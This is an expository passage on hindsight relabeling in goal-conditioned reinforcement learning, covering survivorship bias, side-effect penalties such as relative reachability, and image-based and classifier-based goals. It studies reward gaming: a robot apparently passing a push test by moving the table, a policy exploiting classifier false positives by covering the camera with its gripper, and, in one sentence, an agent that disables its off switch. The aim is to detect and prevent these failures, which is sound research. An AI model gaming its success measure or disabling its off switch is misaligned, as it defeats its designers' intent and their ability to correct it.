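The simplest case the argument leaves open is a tie. If pushing and dragging take equally long, both are optimal, and a learner may settle on either. The order of the training data or a small error in the value estimates could determine which one it learns, and relabeling affects both of these. An agent trained with relabeling might therefore drag while one trained without it pushes, and neither result would contradict the argument.

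Limited network capacity creates another problem. Blier and Ollivier show that an average HER update reduces the squared error in the value estimates, weighted by how HER samples states, actions and goals. The weighting makes no difference if the network can bring every error to zero. Otherwise, the network has to trade errors against one another, and the choice of goals affects where its estimates are accurate. An agent trained mostly on goals it reached by accident may be most accurate around those goals.

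#### Luck that looks like skill

When outcomes depend partly on chance, relabeling can change which route a robot learns to prefer, even in a tiny problem. Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022) tested this on a small grid in *USHER*. A robot could take a short path past a square that had a 75 per cent chance of stopping it, or a longer path with no risk. They trained one learner with HER and another with ordinary Q-learning, which keeps the original goals. The HER learner took the short path, succeeded less often and earned less reward. Both learners stored their values in a table, so the limits of a neural network can't explain the difference.

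Schramm and colleagues call the cause survivorship bias. When the square stops the robot, no position beyond it can become a substitute goal. The relabeled data for goals beyond the square therefore include only successful crossings.

They derive the size of the distortion. For a substitute goal g, the apparent probability of a next state s′ is its true probability multiplied by

(chance that g becomes the substitute, given s′) / (chance that g becomes the substitute, given only s and a).

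A robot that has crossed the square safely is four times as likely to reach a goal beyond it as one about to try. This ratio of 4 turns the true 25 per cent chance of a safe crossing into 100 per cent.

Keeping some original goals in the buffer reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Suppose robots make 100 attempts to reach the same goal just beyond the square, and the software keeps the original goal for 20 attempts and relabels the other 80 with their final states. Of the 20 originals, 5 succeed. Of the other 80, the software assigns the goal beyond the square to the 20 that got across and the square itself to the 60 that stopped there. The data for the goal beyond the square now contain 25 successes in 40 attempts, a rate of 62.5 per cent instead of 25.

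The usual justification for swapping goals, that the goal doesn't affect how the world responds, holds only when the goal is fixed in advance. The software picks a hindsight goal after seeing what happened, so that goal carries information about the outcome. Schramm and colleagues trace a mistake in an earlier attempt to correct HER to confusing the two kinds of goal. Their own method weights each transition to cancel the ratio, and in their experiments it counteracted the bias without learning more slowly than HER.

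Blier and Ollivier count robotic environments among the deterministic ones, where this bias should vanish. But in Farama's version of the pushing task, none of the 25 numbers that the agent observes describes the movable table. Friction will soon stop a block sliding at 10 cm per second across a still table, but a block riding at the same speed on a sliding table may keep going. The agent can observe the same numbers in both cases and see different outcomes.

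A simulator that is deterministic as a whole can look random to an agent that sees only part of it. A sliding table would violate the theorem's assumption that the observed state and the action determine the next state. Relabeling could then make dragging look more reliable than it is, because the relabeled copies use as goals only places the block reached. The size of this effect in FetchPush is unknown.

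#### Rewards from several steps at once

Some variants of HER add up the rewards from several recorded steps before using the value estimate for the rest. This can speed up learning, but the actions after the first one came from an older policy, often pursuing a different goal. Suppose an arm makes a good push toward 12 cm, then wastes two steps because it was aiming for 30 cm. When the recording is relabeled with 12 cm as the goal, the wasted steps count against the push and make it look worse than it was, even in a deterministic environment.

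*Bias-reduced Multi-step Hindsight Experience Replay for Efficient Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents two algorithms that reduce this error. The version of HER described earlier avoids the error because it looks only one step ahead.

#### Accidents as training examples

If relabeling contributed to Chopra's case, it most plausibly did so by helping the arm discover that it could move the block by moving the table. Early in training, an arm moves almost at random. It might press on the table and shift it, leaving the block 12 cm from where it started. In the relabeled copy of that attempt, the movement counts as a successful example of how to move a block 12 cm.

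A block that ends at a random spot in the pushing area passes the original test at most 8.7 per cent of the time, while the relabeled copy of that attempt always passes. Accidental table movements therefore count as successes at least eleven times as often after relabeling as under the original test.

Relabeling does the same for accidental pushes of the block, however. If random movements shift the table in one attempt for every ten in which they push the block, the ratio is still about one to ten after relabeling. It gives the learner many more examples of both without favouring the table. The result depends on which accident happens more often and which is easier to repeat.

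A small lead might still grow, because the agent gathers new data with its current policy. An arm that has begun to drag the table will mostly record more dragging. Relabeling starts this cycle early, when the arm has tried very little. It might equally favor pushing at first, and then the agent might never learn that the table can move.

#### Learning anything at all

Without relabeling, Andrychowicz and colleagues' agents never learned to push a box. An arm that can't learn to push probably won't learn to drag a table either, so relabeling may have been necessary for Chopra's result, even if the test was at fault. OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research* also announced the Fetch tasks together with a ready-made implementation of HER.

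Without relabeling, a designer might have to write a more detailed reward, and could notice while writing it that the table's position matters. But detailed rewards can also have loopholes, as in the case of the Lego arm.

Sparse rewards do not always need relabeling, so whether a task can be learned without it has to be checked for each task. Wang and colleagues compared their method with SAC (soft actor-critic), a standard off-policy algorithm, both with and without HER. In the two humanoid mazes, SAC without HER learned faster at first than the deep contrastive networks, which eventually caught up. In three of the mazes with a four-legged ant robot, the 64-layer contrastive agent passed the final score of SAC without HER almost immediately, so SAC without HER had probably learned almost nothing there.

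### How to separate the causes

To find out how much relabeling contributed to the moved table, one would train agents with and without relabeling on the same success test and record what happens to the table. A simple comparison would have two problems: an agent that never succeeds doesn't show which route it would take, and if both routes are equally fast, a difference in how often agents take each one proves little. The following design avoids both problems.

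1. Make the table movable but heavy, so that dragging it takes clearly longer than pushing the block. The best policy then pushes, and an agent that keeps dragging has failed to find it.
2. Put some targets close to the block, but outside the tolerance, so that an agent without relabeling sometimes succeeds by chance and has something to learn from.
3. Let one agent collect all the data. Train two learners on the same recordings, one with relabeled goals and one with only the original goals.
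4. Repeat the training with each learner collecting its own data.
5. Throughout training, test all the agents on the same desired goals and measure how far the table moved in each successful attempt.

In the third step, both learners see the same table movements, so any difference between them must come from the labels. If the difference is larger in the fourth step, the increase comes from what each learner went on to try.

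If relabeling only speeds up discovery, the relabeled agent should start dragging the table sooner and stop as it learns to push well. If relabeling gets agents stuck, they should still be dragging long after agents without it have learned to push. A second run with a light table, for which dragging is faster than pushing, would test the central argument directly. Given enough training, agents with and without relabeling should both drag.

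Nobody seems to have published this experiment for the pushing task. The nearest equivalent is the grid experiment by Schramm and colleagues, which compared routes under the same reward with and without relabeling and showed that relabeling can make a learner choose a worse route. However, the bias in that experiment came from chance. A table that slides whenever the arm drags it would not produce the same bias if the agent could observe the table's motion.

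Wang and colleagues ran something close to the third step to study network depth. A "collector" network gathered all the data, and a deep and a shallow learner both trained on it. When the collector was deep, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one in all three tasks. When the collector was shallow, it explored less and both learners did poorly; the deep learner could not make up for movements missing from the data.

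The same is probably true of the table. Relabeling can't supply a movement that never happened, so a learner can learn to drag the table from recordings only if some arm has already moved it. But relabeling can make a rare movement much more useful for training, which is why the shared recordings matter in the proposed design.

Wang and colleagues compare SAC with and without HER, but their results don't show whether relabeling changes how a humanoid moves. They report scores for these agents and describe falls, walks and vaults only for the contrastive ones. We can't infer the movement from the scores, because in the U-shaped maze the 64-layer humanoid scored fifty times as high as the 4-layer one but still collapsed at the wall.

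## A broken vase on the way to the goal

A robot in a kitchen can reach its goal and leave something broken behind. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses a stock example from research on side effects, in which an agent has to get from A to B as fast as possible and a vase stands on the shortest path. If the agent breaks the vase, that is a side effect, a change to the world that the designer would not want and the success test does not detect.

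### Four steps or six

In this made-up example, a floor has an upper and a lower row of five squares, each numbered 0 to 4. A box starts on lower 0, its target is lower 4, and a vase stands on lower 2. The robot can push the box one square left, right, up or down per step, and the vase breaks if the box enters its square. The straight route takes four steps and breaks the vase, while going around it through the upper row takes six.

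Each step gives a reward of −1, there is no discounting, and the attempt ends when the box reaches the goal. The total reward is −4 for the straight route and −6 for the detour, so the best policy takes the straight route and breaks the vase. Relabeling does not change which policies are best.

Suppose the designer adds a one-time penalty p for breaking the vase. The straight route then earns −4 − p, and the detour earns more if p is above 2. This threshold is the number of extra steps in the detour, so it depends on the layout. With a penalty of 3, the robot goes round. If someone moves the furniture so that the detour takes eight steps, the robot breaks the vase again, because −7 is higher than −8.

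A penalty discourages the robot from breaking the vase but does not forbid it. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) makes a related criticism of most safe reinforcement learning, which limits the total discounted cost. Such a limit is convenient, but it does not guarantee that a constraint holds at every step.

### One failed attempt under three designs

Early in training, the robot pushes the box three squares to the right, through the vase, and leaves it on lower 3 until the attempt ends at 20 steps. The software makes a copy of the attempt with its final state as the goal. The copy's effect on the learner depends on how the designer has handled the vase.

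If the goal contains only the box's square, the new goal is "box on lower 3". The relabeled copy reaches it in three steps, for a return of −3. The copy accurately records the fastest way to that square, and from it the learner learns to reach squares beyond the vase by going through the vase. The robot may well observe whether the vase is intact, but this doesn't affect the reward.

The designer could instead make the vase part of the goal and ask for "box on lower 4, vase intact". Once the straight route breaks the vase, the robot can no longer pass the test, so that route earns −20, compared with −6 for the detour. The designer doesn't need to add a penalty. But, as with the misplaced table, the relabeled copy counts as a success at a goal nobody will request, here "box on lower 3, vase broken".

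Relabeling can produce an example of a box beyond an intact vase only from an attempt in which the robot went around the vase. Until the robot has made some of these attempts, the vase is broken in every example of a box delivered beyond it. The network may carry over the behavior in those examples when the goal includes an intact vase, because the two goals differ in only one number.

The choice of units can also determine whether an attempt that breaks the vase counts as a success. Suppose the software codes an intact vase as 0 and a broken one as 1, and measures distance over the box's coordinates and the vase together. With positions in metres and a tolerance of 0.05, any attempt that breaks the vase fails. With positions in centimetres and a tolerance of 5, such an attempt passes whenever the box is within 4.9 cm of its target.

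The last option is to leave the vase out of the goal and keep a separate penalty of 3 when the goal changes. The copy's rewards are then −1, −4 and −1, a total of −6, while the detour to lower 3 would total −5. Once the robot has tried both routes, it will prefer the detour. Until then, it may keep breaking the vase, since −6 is still much better than the total for never arriving.

| Treatment of the vase | Goal in the copy | Return of the copy | Best route to the original target |
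|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | Box on lower 3 | −3 | Through the vase (−4 against −6) |
| Part of the goal | Box on lower 3, vase broken | −3 | Round it (−6 against −20) |
| Separate penalty of 3 | Box on lower 3 | −6 | Round it (−6 against −7) |

The separate penalty works only if the software also subtracts it in the copies. A designer might subtract it in the simulator's code, outside the reward function that relabeling calls, and then only the originals would carry the penalty. If there are four copies per original, a ratio that worked well for Andrychowicz and colleagues, and the mix of goals is the same in both, the average penalty for breaking the vase falls from 3 to 0.6. This is below the threshold of 2, so the robot breaks the vase. The designer would have to set the penalty above 10 to prevent it. Relabeling does cause the damage in this case, because a robot that learned only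 from the originals would go around the vase.

### Which costs survive a change of goal

*Strict Subgoal Execution* (2025), a paper on long tasks that an agent splits into subgoals, writes relabeling as a replacement:

(s, a, r, s′, g) → (s, a, R(s, a, s′, g′), s′, g′).

After relabeling, the software can still apply a penalty if it can compute it from the stored state s, action a and next state s′, together with the new goal g′. It can do this for breaking the vase, because the vase is intact in s and broken in s′.

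To penalize only the step on which the vase breaks, the software needs the states before and after that step. The usual reward depends only on the new state and the goal, so it cannot distinguish a vase that has just broken from one that broke long ago. With that reward, the designer could only penalize every step on which the vase is broken. The straight route would then be penalized three times, and an attempt that began with a broken vase would be penalized at every step.

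A penalty that depends on history requires extra stored information. Suppose the robot must never touch the vase. It might knock the vase and set it back exactly where it stood, ending in the same state s_T as an attempt that never came near the vase. Any goal map φ, however detailed, gives the same φ(s_T) for both attempts, so relabeling from the final state cannot tell them apart.

The designer can fix this by adding memory to the state, such as a flag that starts at 0 and switches permanently to 1 at the first contact. The final state then records whether contact occurred, and the goal map can include the flag. A rule that allows one collision but not two would need a counter instead.

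Relabeling can also make penalties wrong when they depend on the goal. Suppose a robot is penalized for moving anything its instruction does not mention. In an attempt at "move the vase to the shelf", moving the vase carries no penalty. If the software relabels the attempt as "push the box to lower 3", moving the vase should be penalized, so copying the stored zero would be a mistake. Some penalties depend on the original request, such as one for entering a room that the user had put off limits for that errand. The software has to keep a copy of that request, because relabeling overwrites it.

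### Relabeling in safe goal-reaching

Cao, Yan and colleagues (2024) start from a similar problem in *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Tasks with Recovery Policy*, where a glass bottle stands between a robot and the place where it has to put an object. Their reward depends on the goal, but their cost depends only on the state and action, so changing the goal leaves the cost unchanged. From recorded data, the robot learns one policy that pursues the goal and a "recovery" policy that takes over whenever the estimated future cost of the next action exceeds a limit.

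The method also filters attempts before relabeling them. An attempt gets a new goal only if it ends outside the unsafe area, and otherwise it keeps its original goal. This filter is weak because it checks only the last state. The failed attempt in the constructed example ends one square past the vase, so it would still get a new goal. Most of the safety therefore has to come from the cost and the recovery policy.

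On a simulated pushing task with an obstacle, the method succeeded in 96.7 per cent of attempts at an average cost of 0.978. WGCSL, a goal-reaching method without the recovery policy, succeeded in 78.3 per cent at a cost of 1.493. Safety does not usually improve success this much. Cao and colleagues note that collisions tended to hinder the task, whereas breaking a vase can be a shortcut.

*Safe Multi-Agent Navigation guided by Goal-Conditioned Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also learns separate estimates of distance and safety. It then removes unsafe links from a graph of stored states before planning a route.

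Li and Zitnik (2025), in *Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning*, object that solid obstacles don't separate reaching a goal from avoiding hazards, because a robot that learns to reach the goal must already have learned to avoid the obstacles. So they let a simulated Fetch arm pass through a forbidden box, and they relabel the hazard as well as the goal.

1. The software takes a recording of an arm moving at random and makes its final state the goal.
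2. It places a forbidden box in the space afterwards, checks whether the arm entered it, and stores the answer as a marker: 1 for avoided, 0 for entered.
3. It copies the recording and draws new boxes until the answer flips.
4. A transformer, a network that predicts sequences, learns to predict the arm's actions from the goal, the box and the marker. At test time the marker is always 1.

A condition that depends on history requires extra stored information, such as the marker. The marker describes the whole path, so the final state does not need to show what happened along the way.

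Li and Zitnik compared their method, RADT, with WGCSL, RbSL (Cao and colleagues' recovery method) and AM-Lag, which adds a weighted penalty for constraint violations. They trained RADT on boxes up to 0.16 wide and tested it on wider ones without retraining, but retrained the other methods for each width.

| Method | Steps inside the box, width 0.16 | Success | Steps inside the box, width 0.24 | Success |
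|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADT | 4.9% | 98.9% | 40.9% | 100% |
| AM-Lag | 1.1% | 95.0% | 45.7% | 96.4% |
| RbSL | 36.2% | 99.4% | 70.1% | 100% |
| WGCSL | 46.2% | 100% | 72.9% | 98.9% |

At the smaller width, WGCSL reached the target every time but spent nearly half its steps in the forbidden box. It would rank first on a benchmark that reported only success. RADT avoids the box much better, but at the larger width it still spends two steps in five there.

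Li and Zitnik measure cost as the share of an attempt's steps that are forbidden, because they found in preliminary experiments that a policy could keep the total number of forbidden steps low by rushing straight through the box. This measure suits a slow zone on a road better than a vase. In the constructed example, the straight route spends one of its four steps on the vase's square, a cost of 25 per cent. If the robot took 16 extra steps outside that square, the cost would drop to 5 per cent, but the vase would still be broken.

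Someone also has to mark the vase as a region to avoid. Hindsight boxes mostly don't represent anything specific, so the arm learns from them to steer around marked regions, not that vases break. The hazard must also be a region of the recorded state, which would rule out the movable table in the Fetch task because the agent's observations don't include it.

Li, Duan and Xu (2026) use failure differently in *Arrive and Survive*. They show that leaving failures out of contrastive learning, the method that trained the vaulting humanoid, makes goal-reaching values systematically too high, which can reinforce unsafe actions. They add a single bit that records whether the attempt ended in failure. Across twelve navigation and locomotion tasks, their agents spent at least about as much time at the goal as ordinary contrastive agents, with pronounced gains in nine. A robot's fall sets this bit automatically,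 but a broken vase sets it only if the designer decides that the breakage ends the attempt.

### Measuring damage without naming the vase

Listing every hazard in advance soon becomes impractical. Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper therefore penalizes the robot for losing options. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x: the expected value of γᴺ under the best policy, where N is the number of steps from x to y. It is 0 if y is out of reach. The relative reachability penalty compares the current state s with a baseline state b, such as the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing:

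d(s; b) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where |S| is the number of states. The agent receives its task reward minus β · d, with β setting how much the penalty counts.

The constructed floor has 19 states, nine with the vase intact (the box can't share the vase's square) and ten with it broken. With γ = 1, every reachability is 0 or 1. Breaking the vase makes the nine intact states unreachable, so d = 9/19, or about 0.47. Going round the vase makes no states unreachable. If the software applies the penalty once, the robot goes round when β is above about 4.2. The designer doesn't have to mention the vase in the reward, but the state must include it.

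Krakovna and colleagues tested the relative reachability penalty on a grid where the shortest path pushes a box permanently into a corner. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the baseline state was still reachable, failed. Even the careful way of moving the box made that state unreachable, so both ways incurred the maximum penalty. Relative reachability gave near-optimal results because pushing the box into the corner makes more states unreachable than moving it carefully does.

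Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Each has its own value estimate Qᵢ, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The robot is penalized for any action that changes how well it could pursue other objectives. The full method got the best outcome on all five small grids, while an ordinary learner did so on only two. Five random reward functions were enough to serve as the other objectives, which suggests that breaking things interferes with most objectives.

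*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a test world much larger than these tiny grids, based on Conway's Game of Life, and concluded that such measures needed more research before they could work there. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried one such measure in SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward. The agent earned reward for building or removing certain patterns, and the side-effect score measured how much it disturbed green cells that the reward ignored.

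On the four tasks, the agent caused about 28, 75, 63 and 39 per cent of the side effects that an agent without the penalty caused. It earned less reward on only one of them. The lowest figure may be too low, because the default settings left just over half the side effects in a later set of runs on the same task.

In 2020 Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, turned the penalty into a reward for staying able to do other tasks later. Each future task i is a goal state, drawn with probability F(i), and Vᵢ(s) is the expected value of γᴺ for reaching that goal from s. In a deterministic world the extra reward is

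β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · min(Vᵢ(s), Vᵢ(b)),

where D(s) is 1 at the end of the current task and 1 − γ before it. The minimum removes any credit for keeping open a task that would have become impossible anyway.

Vᵢ is a goal-conditioned value, the kind of quantity a relabeling agent learns. Krakovna and colleagues estimated it with one network for all goals. On each transition, they updated the network for ten goals drawn from states the agent had visited. Using this estimate reduced side effects per episode from 1 to 0.12 on a vase grid, and from 3 to 1.04 on a puzzle with three boxes. Calculating Vᵢ exactly avoided all side effects on the smaller grids but ran out of memory on the puzzle.

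An agent trained with relabeling therefore has much of what it needs to detect lost options, but its goals must include the state of the vase. If they specify only the box's square, every square is still reachable after the vase breaks, so the measured loss is zero.

How the software picks substitute goals also matters. If it takes them only from later in the same attempt, it never pairs a broken vase with the goal of an intact one, because a broken vase never becomes intact again. The penalty depends on that pairing. *Actionable Models* (2021) explains that, in general, hindsight relabeling gives examples of actions that reach goals but no evidence about actions that don't, so the estimated values of actions that don't may be too high. Here, the network might estimate that the robot could still get the intact vase back. Drawing goals from other attempts, or keeping enough original requests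 for an intact vase, would supply the missing pairs.

### Compared with what?

All three measures need a baseline, and each of the usual choices can give the agent a reason to do something odd.

- If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop changes it did not cause. On a grid with a sushi conveyor belt, agents with this baseline took the dish off the belt before a hungry customer could eat it.
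- If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing from the start, the agent may undo its own work. One that earned a reward for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt put it back afterwards, because the vase breaks in the baseline.
- If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent skipped only its last action, it has no reason to prevent delayed damage. An agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless it closes the door. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so leaving the door open costs nothing more.

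Turner and colleagues favored the last baseline in 2019 because it stops the agent from putting the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues moved away from it in 2020, recommending instead that designers compare with inaction from the start and reward the agent in every state where the task is still done. The agent then loses reward if it returns the vase to the belt. The usual −1 or 0 reward has this form if the episode continues after the agent reaches the goal. The designer still has to specify which effects the task is meant to have, which seems fair to ask, since that list is much shorter than a list of everything to avoid.

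Doing nothing can itself be a bad choice. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this literature uses the baseline as a reference point for impact, not as a standard of good performance. That answers part of the worry, but it doesn't resolve Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. If the baseline is a crash, the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. They suggest "follow the road" as a better baseline but concede that such a baseline is hard to define without reference to the task.

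Side-effect penalties can also fall on changes that people want, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. According to the 2018 paper, a large enough task reward will outweigh the penalty for the eggs, while the few seconds saved by walking through a vase will not. The agent's behavior therefore depends on the penalty's weight, λ. With attainable utility preservation on the small grids, reaching the goal ends the episode, which reduces every auxiliary value to zero. The penalty ratio is then 1 and the reward for finishing is 1 − λ, so an agent with λ above 1 never finishes. In SafeLife, raising the final weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher settings it stopped moving.

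Researchers also disagree over whether to penalize gains in options. Relative reachability penalizes only lost options, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) likewise averages only negative changes. Turner and colleagues penalize gains too, because an agent that disables its off switch gains options and would otherwise receive no penalty. However, this also penalizes a robot that unlocks a useful cupboard. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalizing every difference can hinder desirable change.

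Researchers tune the weight until the agent is useful. In the 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues chose the largest β that still let the agent complete its task or, when a network estimated the values, earn at least 90 per cent of the full reward. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead adjusts λ while the agent is running and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This requires a signal of which outcomes were undesirable, so a person or a system still has to detect that the vase was broken.

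## Goals given as images

Success tests missed the moved table and the broken vase because the designer had left them out of the goal. Using a photograph as the goal seems to avoid this problem. The user arranges the scene as it should look at the end, photographs it with the robot's own camera, and gives the policy that image as its goal. The goal map φ then maps each state to the camera's image of it, so nobody has to list features or build an object tracker.

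*Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2018) uses images as goals because they are general. A fixed list of coordinates stops working when the number of objects changes, but an image has the same number of pixels whether it shows two pucks or none. Images also suit relabeling because the last camera frame of a failed attempt can serve as the substitute goal for that attempt.

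To compute a reward, the software has to compare the current image with the goal image. The designer has to choose how to measure the distance between images instead of choosing features directly, and that measure determines which features affect the reward.

### What a pixel distance rewards

The simplest distance between two images is the sum of the squared differences between their pixels. In a made-up image of 84 × 84 pixels, the table has the value 0 and anything on it has the value 1. The arm is a bar 20 pixels wide and 50 long, so it covers 1,000 pixels, while the puck covers 50.

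If the puck is in the wrong place, 100 pixels differ from the goal image, 50 where the puck should be and 50 where it is, which gives a squared distance of 100. The same calculation gives 2,000 for a misplaced arm.

| Current image | Squared distance to the goal image |
|---|---|
| Arm in place, puck elsewhere | 100 |
| Arm elsewhere, puck in place | 2,000 |
| Arm one pixel too far to the side, puck in place | 100 |
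| Arm and puck in place, every pixel 0.12 brighter | 102 |

By this measure, a robot that puts its arm in the right pose and ignores the puck ends up 20 times closer to the goal than one that delivers the puck and leaves its arm elsewhere. No tolerance fixes this, because the robot can pass without touching the puck unless the tolerance is below 100, and a tolerance that strict also fails an arm that is one pixel off.

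The image distance also gives the robot little guidance on where to push. A round puck covering 50 pixels is about 8 pixels across. Once the puck is more than 8 pixels from its target, the image distance stays at 100, so the robot gets no reward for moving the puck closer until it begins to overlap the target.

### Practising on imagined goals

In RIG (reinforcement learning with imagined goals), Nair and colleagues replaced the pixel distance with a distance between compressed versions of the images.

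1. The robot moves at random while its camera records images, 10,000 of them for most tasks.
2. The software trains a variational autoencoder on the images. This is a pair of neural networks: an encoder e that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, z, and a decoder that tries to redraw the image from z. Training also pushes the encodings toward a bell curve, so that numbers drawn at random from the curve stand for plausible images.
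3. Before each attempt, the software draws a random encoding z_g from a bell curve fitted to the recorded images. This is the imagined goal, a scene that nobody has photographed.
4. The policy acts on the encoding of the current image and on z_g. Its reward after each step is r = −‖e(s′) − z_g‖, where s′ is the new image.
5. When the software trains on stored transitions, it relabels them. Half of the new goals are freshly imagined, and half are encodings of frames from later in the same attempt, as in HER.
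6. From time to time, the software trains the encoder further on the images that the improving policy has collected.

At test time, the user supplies a photograph g, and the software encodes it as z_g = e(g).

Only goals taken from later frames are hindsight goals. An imagined goal may be far from what happened, and the relabeled transition then gets a low reward. Such transitions are still useful because hindsight goals alone give no examples of actions that miss the goal.

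RIG sets no tolerance for how close an attempt must come to its goal, so no attempt counts as a success during training. The encoder replaces a hand-written goal map, and its training determines which differences between scenes are large. Because this training continues, two images that the encoder places close together early on may be further apart later.

An encoder trained to reconstruct pixels could easily favor large objects over small ones too. In the made-up image, a decoder that painted bare table over the puck would get only 50 of 7,056 pixels wrong, while one that left out the arm would get 1,000 wrong. If z were too small to encode everything, training would favor leaving out the puck, and the reward would then be the same wherever the puck was.

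In practice, the encodings kept enough information about the puck to be useful. Nair and colleagues tested RIG on a simulated Sawyer robot arm, whose tasks were reaching a point, pushing one or two pucks, opening a door, and picking up a ball. They compared it with HER on raw images, with two older methods that also compressed images, and with an "oracle" that learned from the true positions. RIG did better than every method except the oracle, and with two pucks it beat the oracle too.

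RIG learned to push a puck with a real robot arm after about 25,000 steps of experience. Over 15 test attempts, the puck ended an average of 4.5 cm from its goal, compared with 14.9 cm for HER. RIG's standard deviation was 2.5 cm, so many of its attempts would probably have missed the 5 cm success threshold used in the Fetch tasks.

Both HER and RIG used hindsight relabeling, so the gap between them isn't evidence against it. The HER agent worked from raw pixels, and its reward was based on pixel distance. In separate tests on the simulated pushing task, Nair and colleagues changed one part of RIG at a time. The agent learned faster when the reward used the distance between encoded images instead of pixel distance, and it did much worse without relabeling. Relabeling with a mix of imagined goals and later frames gave the best results.

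Using images as goals also affected how Nair and colleagues scored their simulated tasks. The goal in Fetch pushing leaves out the gripper, but they measured how far both the arm and the puck were from their positions in the goal image. An image of the finished scene usually shows the arm, so their agent had to match the arm's position too. For the real arm, they measured only the puck's distance.

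### What a photograph fixes by accident

A user who photographs a mug on a coaster also records the lamp, the curtains, and the position of the robot's elbow. The user probably doesn't care about any of these, but nothing in the image shows that. Vélez García and colleagues found the same problem with full-state goals.

In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019), a robot has to put a book into any empty slot on a shelf. A single goal image can't express this task because it shows the book in one particular slot. The robot would have to use that slot even when another was nearer and just as good.

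Unwanted details harm a pass-or-fail test more than a distance reward. In the made-up example, the brighter room adds 102 to the squared distance of every attempt, as long as the arm and puck stay in view, so the best attempt still ranks first. But with a tolerance below 100, no attempt in that room can succeed.

When designers relabel with frames from the same attempt, the goal images usually have the same light and background as the agent's other observations. The agent therefore gets no practice with a goal photograph taken on another day, and designers may not notice this problem during training.

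Imagined goals are more varied, but some may be impossible to reach. *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (2019) criticizes RIG for assuming that the robot can reach any recorded state at any time. If the recordings include both red and blue pucks, the software may give a robot with a red puck in front of it a goal image that shows a blue one.

Photographs also leave out information about the scene. A single frame doesn't show whether a puck is at rest or sliding through its target, and it can't show a broken vase behind the robot arm or outside the frame. A designer could crop the goal image to the puck or mask the background, but this means choosing by hand what counts as success, which the photograph was supposed to make unnecessary.

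### Learning success from many examples

A program can learn from many photographs, but not from one, which details of a goal matter. If the mug is on the coaster in all of them while the light and the arm's pose vary, it can learn that only the mug matters. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) use this idea in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*. The user supplies examples of finished states, 1,000 for a simulated maze and 10,000 for a pushing task, and a classifier learns to estimate the probability that a state is a success. The robot is then rewarded for reaching states with a high estimated probability of success.

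The classifier also needs examples of failure. If these come only from a robot moving at random, they will not cover states that a trained policy soon reaches. The classifier still assigns probabilities to these unfamiliar images, and some will be far too high. Because the policy is trained to maximize reward, it tends to find these errors. Singh and colleagues note that a policy exploits false positives, which are failures that the classifier accepts as successes. Training does not push the policy toward successes that the classifier wrongly rejects.

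In Fu and colleagues' method, VICE, the software keeps retraining the classifier, using the policy's own recent states as the examples of failure. For state s and action a, the classifier has the form

D(s, a) = p(s, a) / (p(s, a) + π(a | s)),

where p is the learned model of success and π is the policy. The reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to log p(s, a) − log π(a | s).

A simplified example without the π term shows why this stops the exploit. Suppose a robot has to put a mug on a coaster and discovers that it scores well by holding its gripper in front of the camera. The software retrains the classifier on 100 example images from the user and 100 recent images from the robot, of which 60 show the gripper trick and 40 show the mug properly on the coaster. An ideal classifier outputs the share of each kind of image that came from the user:

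- For the gripper trick, the share is 0 out of 60, so the reward for it collapses.
- For a mug on the coaster, it is 100 out of 140, or 71 per cent.

The robot therefore stops using the trick. When all 100 of its images show real successes, the share settles at 50 per cent, because the classifier can no longer distinguish the robot's images from the user's.

The method also treats real successes as failures, which does little harm as long as the user's examples include similar ones. But if the robot puts a book in a slot that appears in none of the examples, the classifier learns to reject that outcome as it did the gripper trick. The examples must cover every acceptable outcome, or the robot learns a narrower task than the user intended.

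Fu and colleagues measured how far from the goal each agent ended up. In the pushing task, the average was 0.25 with a fixed classifier and 0.09 with VICE. A four-legged robot that had to crawl to a point 3 m away finished 2.71 m short with the fixed classifier and 0.64 m short with VICE. VICE also did better than an agent given the true pass-or-fail reward, which ended up 0.17 from the goal in the pushing task and 1.61 m in the crawling task. This is probably because the classifier's probability rises gradually as the robot gets closer.

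Singh and colleagues then moved to a real robot arm and cut the number of examples to 80 per task. To compensate, they had a person label about 25 to 75 images during training as successes or failures. Each time, their software selected the image that the classifier rated most likely to be a success, because these images are the most likely to expose a false positive. An image labeled a success also becomes a new example, and could show a book in a slot that the first examples had missed.

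| Task | Fixed classifier | Policy's own states as failures | Questions to a person | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

Each success rate comes from only ten trials, but the fixed classifier failed every time. Using the policy's own states wasn't reliable by itself with so few examples. Also asking a person raised the success rate in two of the three tasks.

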